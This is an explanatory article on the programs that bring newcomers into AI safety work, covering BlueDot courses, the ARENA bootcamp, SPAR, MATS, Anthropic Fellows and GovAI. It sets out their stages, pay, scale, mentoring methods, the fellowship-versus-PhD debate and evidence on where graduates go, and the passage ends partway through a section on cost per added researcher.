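# Short courses and mentored fellowships as the main way into AI safety work

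## The stages from a first course to a first job

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses in the subject, says only a few thousand people work on it.

Since about 2022, the people who run and fund the field have expected most newcomers to enter through a series of short programs rather than a doctorate. A newcomer takes a free course lasting a few weeks, sometimes adds a month of intensive programming, and then spends several months on a research project under an experienced mentor. People in the field often write the series as BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, MATS, then a job as a junior researcher. Each name stands for a type of program, and most types have several competing providers.

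### What a participant does at each stage

Many people first meet AI safety in a university group, where students read and discuss papers during term. Through its Pathfinder program, Kairos, an organisation founded in mid-2024 to bring new people into the field, funds and advises the students who run these groups. The program has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100 (Kairos, 2026). Others start with a hackathon, such as the weekend events run by the nonprofit Apart Research, where teams attempt a small project on a set theme. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists one for 6–8 November 2026.

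The first formal stage is a short course, meaning a free reading and discussion course of roughly 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot's are the best known, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, offers one too. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, either over six days or over six weeks. Each of its six units consists of two to three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour video call with about eight peers and a facilitator. The units survey the main research areas:

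- alignment, or getting a model to do what its developers intend;
- interpretability, or working out what a neural network computes internally;
- evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities;
- AI control, which tries to keep a model safe to use even if it is working against its users;
- scalable oversight, or supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check.

Participants do no research in those 30 hours, but graduates who want to produce something can apply for a separate Project Sprint with an expert. Mikhail, who published a roadmap of the programs on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, says that a BlueDot certificate improves an applicant's chances at nearly every later program.

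People who need engineering skills next take a bootcamp, which here means intensive full-time training in machine-learning engineering. The main example is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs for four to five weeks in a shared London office. According to its description for applicants (ARENA, 2026), participants spend most days pair programming, working through structured exercises in twos with teaching assistants in the room. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then build a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and replicate published interpretability results. They next spend a week on reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and a week on evaluations. In the last week they do a small project, usually replicating a paper. ARENA puts its curriculum online, so people without a place can work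 through it alone, and according to Mikhail, many fellowship mentors assume that applicants know the material.

ARENA is not a beginners' program, although it comes second in the chain. Of the 26 people who finished its eighth round in May and June 2026, twelve held or were pursuing a doctorate, and eight came from AI safety work or another fellowship (ARENA, 2026). In the exit survey, which all 26 answered, they guessed on average that learning the same content alone would have taken about 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the program. This estimate may be too favorable, because they had just finished a program they enjoyed (they rated the experience 8.8 out of 10). One participant thought the speed mattered less than having "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

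The next stage after the bootcamp is a mentored fellowship, a fixed-term research project that a working researcher supervises. Some fellowships are part-time, remote and unpaid, while others are full-time, in person and paid.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is the largest of the part-time fellowships. Mentees apply to projects posted by mentors and, if accepted, work in small teams for three months. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, the program ends with an online Demo Day attended by staff of AI safety organisations, and many teams continue afterwards. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. SPAR does not require research experience, though some projects need particular skills. It told applicants to a 2025 round that it did not pay mentees.

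AI Safety Camp works similarly, forming teams around projects that the organisers have already chosen. It scheduled its eleventh edition for January to April 2026, with projects that varied widely; one team aimed to start a YouTube channel of short videos (AI Safety Camp, 2025). The camp listed 27 projects on its site and asked participants for ten hours a week. Mikhail advises people to expect several part-time fellowships in a row, alongside a job if necessary, before one produces a strong first result, preferably a paper at a top machine-learning conference.

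Mikhail regards the full-time fellowships as effectively researcher positions. The largest is MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which runs in Berkeley and London. It groups its fellows into streams, each led by one or more mentors. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, its highest number yet, and moved to three cohorts a year that autumn (MATS, 2026). Selected fellows receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

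The others differ mostly in location, length and whom they admit. LASR Labs, in London, puts fellows into small teams that each take one project from first idea to publication. ERA, in Cambridge, and Pivotal, in London, cover both technical and governance research. PIBBSS looks for researchers from other disciplines, often with doctorates. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, where each fellow meets a senior mentor and a research manager every week. In the round that started in September 2026, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offers machine-learning projects on alignment, control, evaluations and scalable oversight.

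Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have begun to run their own fellowships. At Anthropic, staff pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor over four months. They work mainly with openly available models and public interfaces rather than Anthropic's internal systems. The program has expanded beyond safety research in the narrow sense. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the January 2027 cohort: safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and machine-learning systems and performance. Reinforcement learning and systems performance are also common in capabilities work, which makes AI models more powerful rather than safer, so not every Anthropic fellow should be counted as a safety researcher.

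MATS, Astra and Anthropic each tell applicants either that they need no background in AI safety or that they need no earlier machine-learning experience. Mikhail has the impression, which he calls anecdotal, that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top conference or something equivalent. Both can be true, since a program can be open to people without papers and still admit few of them. If Mikhail is right, most people with no research record will need the part-time stage first.

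People aiming for policy work have a parallel set of programs. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs seasonal fellowships in which each participant does a supervised research project. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also runs a research fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Talos Network focus more on getting people into policy jobs, Horizon in the United States and Talos in the European Union.

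The table gives the practical terms. Pay and dates come from the most recent round with published figures, so a row sometimes lists pay from one round and a cohort from another.

| Stage | Program | Length and format | Pay | Latest cohort or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | University groups | Meetings during term | None | Over 100 organisers with support from Kairos |
| First contact | Apart Research hackathons | Three days | No stipend | 6–8 November 2026 |
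| Short course | BlueDot Impact | 25–40 hours online, in one week or several | None; free to take | Over 10,000 people since 2022 |
| Bootcamp | ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full-time, London | No stipend; housing, meals and travel covered | 26 finished, May–June 2026 |
| Part-time fellowship | SPAR | 3 months, remote, 5–20 hours a week | None | Well over 500 mentees expected, latest round |
| Part-time fellowship | AI Safety Camp | 3 months, online, 10 hours a week | None, unless donors fund stipends | 27 projects, January–April 2026 |
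| Full-time fellowship | MATS | 10–12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month (winter 2027), plus housing, meals and travel | 120 fellows, summer 2026 |
| Full-time fellowship | ERA (from Larkin) | 10 weeks, Cambridge | Stipend, plus meals and transport | January–March 2027 |
| Full-time fellowship | LASR Labs (from Larkin) | 13 weeks, London | £15,000 in total, plus food and travel | June–September 2027 |
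| Full-time fellowship | Astra, at Constellation | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | September 2026–February 2027 |
| Full-time fellowship | Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, Berkeley or London | $3,850 or £2,310 a week | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| Policy fellowship | GovAI | About 3 months, supervised project | Stipend | 36 fellows, January–April 2026 |

A fellow with good results then applies for a junior post at a frontier lab, a research nonprofit or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. In 2026 MATS added another option, a Residency for people who want to pursue their own agenda. It takes up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months, and it counts as a job by most standards, since Larkin gives the pay as $155,000 to $285,000 a year.

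### Where the programs came from

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is the oldest program in the table. It has always run on little money. Its ninth edition, in 2024, had 159 participants and two staff, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. BlueDot grew out of reading groups that organisers in Cambridge started in 2021, and it became a separate organisation in 2022.

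The bootcamp format came from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley. Redwood ran MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp for people who wanted to work on alignment, and then REMIX, in which participants did interpretability research. ARENA took over the format and much of the early material, and moved the bootcamp to London. ERA and Pivotal grew out of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative and its Swiss counterpart. Both groups ran summer research fellowships on risks to human survival in general, then narrowed their focus to AI as interest in it grew.

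SPAR was in its fifth round when Kairos took it over, and it has since grown fivefold. Anthropic's program is the newest of the large ones. It started in December 2024 with places for 10 to 15 people over six months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026).

### How many people take part, and in what order

People who run research fellowships projected that about twenty such programs would take between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. They combined public and private numbers and extrapolated from data through late 2024, so the figure could easily be off by a few hundred. About seven programs for other kinds of work, such as journalism, founding organisations, policy jobs and university organising, were expected to take about 300 between them. In response to this imbalance, Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency in 2026 for generalists,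 meaning people who manage projects and run organisations, and MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders.

An intake of more than 2,000 a year is very large for a field of a few thousand people, but many of these fellows are not full-time, and anyone who does two fellowships counts twice. Mikhail cites more than 400 SPAR mentees for an earlier round, and Kairos expected well over 500 in the latest one. At two rounds a year, SPAR's unpaid, part-time places would make up roughly two fifths of all research fellowship places.

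Few people seem to go through the stages in order. The best evidence is from Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine late-stage programs, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Only 80 of them (12.4%) listed an earlier AI safety fellowship, and 72 had done another one afterwards. Among fellows from MATS, which is at the top of the standard chain, 15.1% had done an earlier fellowship. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Even if all of these moves were towards MATS and no one was counted twice, they would account for only 29 of the 218 MATS fellows.

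These numbers are too low, for reasons that Clay partly acknowledges. People tend to leave less selective programs off their profiles once they have something better to list. The sample also includes years when SPAR was much smaller than it is now, so many of these fellows had fewer earlier stages to pass through. The count covers only fellowships, so it doesn't measure how many people took a BlueDot course first. Even if the true share were three times what Clay found, though, most late-stage fellows would have arrived without an earlier fellowship.

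Mikhail recommends skipping stages for people who already have engineering skill and several publications, telling them to apply only to the top fellowships or directly for jobs. The order of the stages also varies more than the standard chain implies. ERA is a full-time, competitive fellowship, yet 20.2% of its alumni in Clay's data went on to another fellowship and only 9.5% came from one, so it was an early stage for a fair number of people. In policy, thirteen people had moved between GovAI and ERA, as many as between MATS and SPAR, although Clay had only about half as many GovAI profiles as MATS profiles.

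### Who pays

Participants almost never pay for these programs, and every program on Mikhail's roadmap is free to them. The closest to an exception is Algoverse, which runs a free AI safety fellowship and a separate research program that charges tuition. A commenter on the roadmap put that tuition at about $3,000 and objected to including the safety fellowship because of it.

Most of the money comes from philanthropy, and the largest source is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2026 it gave Kairos $50 million for two years, one of its largest commitments to building up the field. Kairos had three employees in January of that year. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total and offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field, and up to $20,000 for small projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and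 Longview Philanthropy also make grants for AI safety work.

The cost of a place varies widely with the format. AI Safety Camp's organisers asked donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, for $40,000 to run the eleventh edition. With about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, that would pay two organisers and support 25 projects, at roughly $2,400 a project. With $300,000, they could have run 40 projects and paid stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 to participants who needed them.

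MATS (2026) offers technical fellows a $6,400 stipend and up to $16,000 of computing a month, not counting housing, meals and travel. Anthropic pays for its own program, which provides each fellow with $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing. This costs Anthropic nearly $32,000 a month per fellow, excluding the mentors' time.

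## The case for a mentored project over a degree

The case for making these programs the main way into AI safety depends on four premises:

1. People learn research fastest by doing it under a mentor.
2. The programs add researchers who would otherwise never have come, or speed up those who would have come late.
3. There are enough mentors and jobs to absorb the graduates.
4. The programs can pick the right people.

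If all four hold, a newcomer should normally take a short course and then a mentored fellowship, and should only occasionally do a doctorate. The usual advice was once closer to the opposite. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, said that people who could get a machine-learning PhD should do so, because the field's biggest shortage was of people with that training.

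Premise 1 alone does not favor fellowships, since doctoral students also do research under a supervisor. Advocates need the stronger claim that a few months with a good mentor are enough to make someone a useful researcher.

### How MATS teaches research

MATS is the largest full-time program to try this. It began in late 2021 with a pilot of five people, including Ryan Kidd, then a physics PhD student in Australia and now MATS's co-executive director. Kidd told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that all five came from BlueDot's forerunner, the first AI Safety Fundamentals course in Cambridge. They spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the first mentor. The next round had about 30 participants, and MATS then got funding for 60. It reported 631 alumni when it advertised its winter 2027 cohort.

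Most of the reading has since moved out of the program, which is now nearly all research. In winter 2023–24, MATS replaced its training phase with discussions of AI safety strategy for all fellows except those mentored by Neel Nanda, who kept a month-long remote curriculum. MATS (2026) now describes its ideal applicant as someone who knows the field about as well as a BlueDot graduate.

A fellow's first step is to find a stream. For the winter 2027 cohort, applicants to the track for experimental work took tests of research taste and coding, and those who passed chose streams. Mentors ranked the applicants, applicants ranked the streams, and MATS used both rankings to make offers. Streams choose projects in different ways. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream set the direction themselves. A large joint stream opens with a session in which dozens of researchers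 from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch ideas, and fellows then have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Either way, a beginner starts from a question that an experienced researcher thinks is worth asking, and in the joint stream also gets some early practice at dropping weak ideas.

Fellows then spend 40 hours a week on the project. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and can ask questions on Slack in between. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan, get past obstacles and coordinate with others. The mentor mainly teaches research judgement, while the manager teaches the habits that keep an open-ended project moving. Around the middle of the program, each fellow submits a research plan in which they must defend their choice of question. At the end, they present a poster at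 a symposium, where they must explain the work to people who have not followed it.

The stipend lets people do all this without another job, and the computing budget determines which experiments they can learn on. That budget has risen quickly. Summer 2026 fellows had $12,000 for computing over the whole program, or about $4,000 a month, which is a quarter of the current maximum for technical fellows.

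MATS expects fellows to work much more independently in the extension that follows the main program. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan and poster. About 75% of fellows continue, and MATS estimates that the extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. That share is consistent with six-month extensions; if every extension lasted twelve months, it would be about three quarters. Most fellows therefore train for considerably longer than the three months of the main program.

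MATS's first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, two weeks shorter than the summer program. MATS said it was adding a third cohort each year to expand capacity, a reason that concerns the number of participants rather than how they are taught.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Kidd argues that programs should be built around mentors because much of research skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot easily put it into words. A textbook can explain how to run a statistical test much more easily than it can explain how a researcher looks at a surprising graph and suspects a bug, or decides after two weeks that an idea is not worth pursuing. In a reply to a report by the research consultancy Arb, Kidd wrote that training a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that the process often requires an apprenticeship with one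 of a small group of mentors.

*The Apprentice Experiment*, an essay on LessWrong, similarly argues that a learner who spends a lot of time one-on-one with a researcher picks up things the researcher could not have written down. The essay links this to Bloom's two-sigma problem, named after the finding that one-on-one tutoring improves results by about two standard deviations. This seems like weak support, because Bloom's pupils were schoolchildren learning set topics with known answers, and the essay leaves open whether tacit knowledge explains the effect at all.

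Kidd also thinks fellows gain from being near other researchers. He told Haimes that people in the shared offices in Berkeley and London hear a lot that nobody publishes, partly because some honest opinions about AI safety would look bad in print. Fellows also get references from well-known mentors. These advantages are real, but they have more to do with access than with learning to do research.

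Fellows' own ratings moderately support the theory. After its winter 2023–24 program, which had 63 fellows, MATS reported an average rating of 8.1 out of 10 for mentorship, and 38% of fellows called it the most valuable part of the program. Most fellows therefore valued something else more, which is a little surprising if the program works mainly through mentorship. The ratings also measure satisfaction rather than learning.

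The quality of fellows' work is also hard to use as evidence because of how MATS chooses people. Kidd told Haimes that it looks for those it can turn into research leads and field-builders fastest, rather than those to whom it can make the largest difference. We should expect such people to do good research afterward even if the program taught them only a little.

### Nanda's method

The most detailed account of how to teach research quickly comes from Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised about 60 MATS fellows. His field is unusually easy to practise in because many experiments take minutes and need little computing power.

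Nanda sorts research skills by how long a learner waits to find out whether they did something well:

- minutes to hours, for writing, running and debugging an experiment;
- days, for understanding the main concepts, exploring a problem without getting stuck, and writing up results;
- weeks, for choosing which experiment to do next and deciding when to abandon a direction;
- months, for coming up with good research ideas, which he regards as the core of research taste.

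Neel Nanda advises beginners to learn research skills roughly from quickest to slowest, and to rely on someone else for the slow ones in the meantime. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste while they develop their own. He thinks this works because such judgement takes years to acquire but very little time to use. For example, a mentor may see in five minutes that an experiment cannot settle the question, which could save a fellow two weeks of work.

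Nanda's timetable has three stages. In the first, learners should spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics. They code a small transformer from scratch, work through parts of ARENA's curriculum and learn a few standard techniques. One is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them cause a behavior. He warns academics in particular against spending months on papers before writing any code.

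Next, the learner spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. In a typical project, they replicate a published result, such as the finding that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls whether it refuses a request, and then test it on a newer model. After each project, they spend at least an hour working out what went wrong. In the third stage, projects last one or two weeks, and the learner drops each one at the end unless it is going very well.

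Nanda also suggests a way to develop research taste, the slowest skill to learn, more quickly. Before each meeting, fellows write down how they expect the mentor to answer their questions, then compare their predictions with the actual answers. Each mismatch teaches them a little about research taste, and they can find several a week instead of waiting months to see how a project turns out.

His trial task for applicants is a short version of the same process. They choose an interpretability problem, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most), and write up what they learned, with up to two more hours for a summary. His ideal application teaches him something new. It states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He also judges whether the applicant chose an interesting problem and doubted their own findings. He wants to see how applicants would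 actually work, so he encourages them to use language models, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless model output. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* quotes a comment in which he says his stream holds no interviews.

Maya, a hypothetical software engineer who knows Python and some machine learning, takes time off work in October 2025. She spends October on the basics and November on small projects. In mid-December she does the trial task and submits it by the 23 December deadline. The later dates come from Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*. Around 12 January 2026 she hears that she is one of about 32 people in the online exploration phase, which starts on 2 February. If the phase follows the same pattern as the previous round, she prepares part-time for three weeks, then works full-time with a partner on a two-week research sprint that ends on 6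 March.

In mid-March Nanda picks about eight people, based largely on their sprints. If Maya is among them, she works with a partner from 1 June to 21 August and aims to submit a paper to a leading machine-learning conference. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over the summer. Maya would finish less than eleven months after starting her first tutorial.

Three quarters of the exploration group do not get that far, though some still benefit. In MATS's eighth round, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

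Five of Nanda's eight fellows in that round had little earlier experience of interpretability, and he reports that all his recent fellows have published a co-first-author paper at a top conference. This is probably the best evidence for premise 1, since it shows that people new to a subfield can do publishable work in it within months. It is weaker evidence that the mentoring was responsible, because Nanda had already seen these people do well alone for 20 hours and then with a partner for two weeks, so they would probably have learned quickly in many settings. The papers by people who missed the final cut also suggest that five weeks and occasional help can be enough for strong applicants to produce a paper.

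### The case for a PhD

Adam Gleave, who runs the alignment nonprofit FAR AI and has a PhD from Berkeley, agrees that mentorship is essential and concludes that more people should do doctorates. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) focuses on the role of research lead, the person who generates research ideas, filters them, and decides how to respond to the results.

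Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a researcher who can choose which ideas to pursue. Carrying out other people's ideas is not enough, because the learner has to practise choosing their own. Testing an idea could easily take six months, but a good adviser can often judge its promise in one meeting. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets far more feedback than someone working alone. So far, this reasoning is very close to Nanda's.

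A doctoral student has three to five years of near-guaranteed funding and, with a relaxed adviser, can work on almost anything. Gleave reckons that this is enough time to try two or more ambitious, risky agendas. A student who fails completely at one still has time for another, while a MATS fellow whose project fails has used up most of the main program. Doctoral students can also learn from other professors, postdocs and senior students, and eventually notice where they disagree.

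People outside AI safety also recognise a PhD, which matters for anyone who may later want to teach, work in another field or persuade mainstream researchers. MATS tells people who mainly want an academic credential that they may want to reconsider applying. Gleave says a doctorate trains people in basic scientific habits, such as comparing a method with a simple baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. In his experience, these habits are often missing from AI safety work by people who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

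Gleave does not recommend doctorates for everyone. He thinks future research engineers will learn faster on a good team, and that a PhD is of limited use for many jobs in communications, operations and project management. He accepts that many PhD students suffer mental health problems, and that a standard program does little to teach them whether a result matters for safety. The main alternatives he considers are independent research and jobs carrying out other people's ideas. A mentored fellowship is neither, so his criticism that independent researchers lack mentors does not apply to it, but his point about how long it takes to develop research taste still applies.

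In one of the two main objections to the essay, a commenter wrote that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave partly agreed, and advised applicants to ask an adviser's current students hard questions before accepting an offer. He added that most people he had seen study under flawed advisers still became good researchers, but acknowledged that this may simply be because universities admitted able people.

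The other objection is how long a PhD takes. Gleave says spending five years on one looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within that time. In January 2026 Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that MATS was planning around a median date of about 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AI that broadly matches human abilities), with roughly a 20% chance by 2028. Someone who began a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032, about a year before that median.

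This argument is strong but not decisive. A commenter pointed out that a PhD that made someone's research three times as good would be worthwhile even if it halved the time they spent on research, since the total would still be 1.5 times as large. The tripling is only an illustration, but research quality does vary enormously between people. Doctoral students also do research, so the years are not lost to the field if the thesis is about safety.

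Nanda sees some value in PhDs, though he does not have one, thinks his career would have gone much worse if he had tried to do one, and says this makes him biased. He lists the usual drawbacks: four to six years, low pay, pressure to publish and very uneven supervision. But he considers a PhD one of the few places to practise setting a research agenda, which is harder to learn in companies where managers set the direction. He thinks the choice of supervisor matters more than the choice between a university and a company. He advises students to look seriously at other options at least every six months, and to leave if something better turns up.

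### Whether three months rewards shallow work

Nanda's method starts with the skills that are quickest to learn and leaves research taste for later. A fellowship might end before participants get to research taste, and it might also teach them to prefer questions they can answer in three months.

A MATS mentor commented on a post that Kidd published in November 2025, objecting that a large majority of the projects at the latest program's poster session seemed fairly shallow. The mentor thought few were heading towards deep scientific work, even allowing for the short time. The mentor compared this with a three-month internship in 2017, spent mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced a few blog posts and nothing that would impress an employer, but the mentor believes it led to deeper thinking afterwards.

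On this account, the problem is incentives. Even if a mentor wants fellows to think carefully, a finished project with a clear result does more for their careers. Another commenter, who came to MATS from outside the field, looked for mentors willing to supervise open-ended thinking and found that most wanted to test specific hypotheses.

The impression comes from one person's quick look at a set of posters, and a shallow first project may still be a good exercise. But the incentive seems real, and MATS adds to it by requiring a convincing plan and poster from fellows who want an extension. The pressure is probably moderate, because more than 80% of those who apply for an extension get one.

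In the same discussion, Kidd said that fellows probably spend much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than they did three years earlier. He thinks this is good and attributes it to a shift towards mentors who do experimental work. But experiments can be deep or shallow, so defending them only partly answers the objection.

The extension is a better answer. A fellow who extends for twelve months has well over a year in total, which is long enough to drop a safe first project and start a harder one. MATS has also partly accepted the objection. When it announced its Residency, it wrote that the field's foundational problems often require "years of sustained, concentrated effort". One Residency track is a two-year post for people who would rather not do a PhD or postdoc. However, the Residency is small and meant for experienced researchers, so most fellows cannot count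 on it.

### Whom each route suits

A fellowship seems clearly better than a degree for someone who wants to run experiments on an existing research agenda, or who isn't sure they like research. They can find out whether they like it through Nanda's trial task, which takes about 20 hours after learning the basics, or through a full fellowship, which takes a summer. A fellowship also suits people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, and researchers from other fields who know how to do research but not what matters in AI safety.

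A PhD makes more sense for someone who wants to lead their own research agenda, has an offer from a good supervisor with time for them, and can work on safety from the start. People interested in theory, where experiments give little quick feedback, probably gain more from the extra years. Gleave himself would usually prefer an engineering job at a top AI safety nonprofit to a PhD with a poor supervisor in a department where nobody works on safety.

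Many people do not have to choose between a degree and a mentored project. MATS says its ideal technical applicant has research experience, generally at postgraduate level, and doctorates are common at ARENA. For these people, a fellowship adds safety research to academic training they already have. Their success is good evidence that a mentored project can redirect a trained researcher within months, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the training. People like Maya, who arrive with engineering skill and no research degree, would be a better test. Nanda has supervised undergraduates and startup founders as well as professors, so people without research degrees do get in, but he does not report their results separately.

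## What is known about where graduates go

Premise 2 says that the programs add researchers who would otherwise never have come, or bring people in sooner. Most programs report something easier to count, which is how many of their graduates now work in AI safety. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- The placement rate is the share of graduates who later work in AI safety, whatever the cause.
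- Acceleration is how much sooner people arrive because of the program.
- The counterfactual effect is the whole difference the program made, compared with what its participants would have done without it. It includes acceleration, but also people who would never have come at all, whom we can call added researchers.

Suppose Maya, the hypothetical software engineer, finishes her fellowship and joins a safety nonprofit in late 2026. She raises the placement rate regardless of what she would have done without the fellowship. If she would have stayed in software, the fellowship added a researcher to the field. If she would have found a similar job a year later, it brought her in a year sooner. But if the nonprofit would have hired her in 2026 anyway, the fellowship didn't affect whether or when she entered the field.

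### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot has made the clearest attempt to separate these quantities. In 2022 it offered places on its alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. It judged from their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and stated plans that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. About two years later, staff looked up everyone in the cohort online and sent out an alumni survey. They found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, which BlueDot reports as 37% of the cohort (123 out of 342 is closer to 36%).

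Excluding the original 18 leaves 105 people. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot counts them as accelerated by the course. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared what they wrote in 2022 with what they did afterward, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not be in the field without the course. In its conclusion, however, BlueDot credits the course with all 20. Even on that more generous count, the people the course added to the field were about 6% of those it accepted.

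The 6% could be too high. Interest in AI grew enormously after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some of the 20 would probably have found the subject another way. People also tend to credit a course they liked, and BlueDot was judging its own work without a comparison group. The 108 applicants without an offer could have served as a rough one, although they were presumably weaker on average.

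It could also be too low, because BlueDot in effect assumed that everyone who wanted to enter the field would eventually have done so, and many people who plan a career change never make it. If a fifth of the 85 would have given up without the course, then the course added another 17 researchers, and the share rises to about 11%. The 342 also include people who barely took part, because BlueDot often did not know in 2022 who had attended.

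The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of the 20. If only half of them entered the field because of the course, the cost is £15,000 each. So a short course can be a very good use of money even if its counterfactual effect per student is small.

### The 80% figures

Placement rates for the late-stage fellowships are much higher. MATS had trained 446 fellows when it recruited for summer 2026. It told applicants that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. MATS did not explain in the recruiting post how it calculated these percentages.

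In an older but better-documented survey from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The response rate implies about 156 alumni, so the true share was between 36%, if no nonrespondents worked in the field, and 90%, if all of them did. It was probably somewhat below 78%, because people whose careers are going well are more likely to answer. Independent research can also be precarious. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

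MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. In an unsigned analysis, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound. The analysis is not much use for placement, since its text puts 50% to over 80% of each cohort at safety organisations while its table has 83% to 100%. The table's counts of how alumni thought MATS had helped them are more interesting:

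| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill was mentioned most often, but CVs and references together got 51 mentions. This matters for premise 2 because a better CV can decide which qualified applicant gets a job. If a nonprofit has one vacancy and a MATS fellow is hired over an equally good physicist, MATS has changed who works in AI safety without changing how many people do. Asking the fellow would not reveal this, because the fellow did get the job thanks to MATS.

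Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also puts the rate at about 80%, across nine fellowships. Clay produced the number quickly, using AI tools to extract data from 647 LinkedIn profiles and personal judgement to decide who counted. When asked for a definition, Clay admitted to "eyeballing it a bit", and two commenters were surprised that the rate was so high. The agreement with MATS is weaker support than it looks, because a third of the profiles belong to MATS fellows and people who have left the field have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimates that the dataset covers only part of each program's alumni.

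All of these are also snapshots, so they miss people who arrive and then leave. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a participant in the Generator Residency who came in fairly sure they wanted to work in the field, burned out quickly and went back toward a more conventional career. The post also cites a survey of around 80 people in AI safety and other high-impact causes, in which 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. That sample was small and self-selected, but a placement rate measured three years after a fellowship would still be more useful than one measured at six months.

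### How much sooner people arrive

Speeding people up could matter as much as adding researchers, but almost nobody has measured it. BlueDot does not say how many months sooner the 85 people it sped up started this work. If it was six months each, the course added about 42 years of work. If the 20 added researchers each stay for five years, they contribute 100 years. To match that, the course would have to have sped up the 85 by about 14 months each, which seems a lot for a reading course.

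In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni about the timing of their publications rather than their careers. Ten percent said the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, though "possibly" is weak evidence. Some individual cases are stronger evidence. The founders of Timaeus, a research organisation that started from work at MATS, thought that something like their agenda would have appeared anyway, but that they had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

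ARENA participants' own estimate of how long they would have needed alone implies that the bootcamp saved them about a month.

Kairos used to think that its most promising participants (for SPAR, roughly the top tenth) took one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, with people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. If that is right, the programs should not get credit for most of the speed-up, because it comes from events in the world.

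### What an added researcher costs

Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp gives the only published cost per added researcher for a mentored program. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment. Arb Research later disclosed that its two directors were camp alumni, but says that the lead author, Sam Holton, investigated independently.

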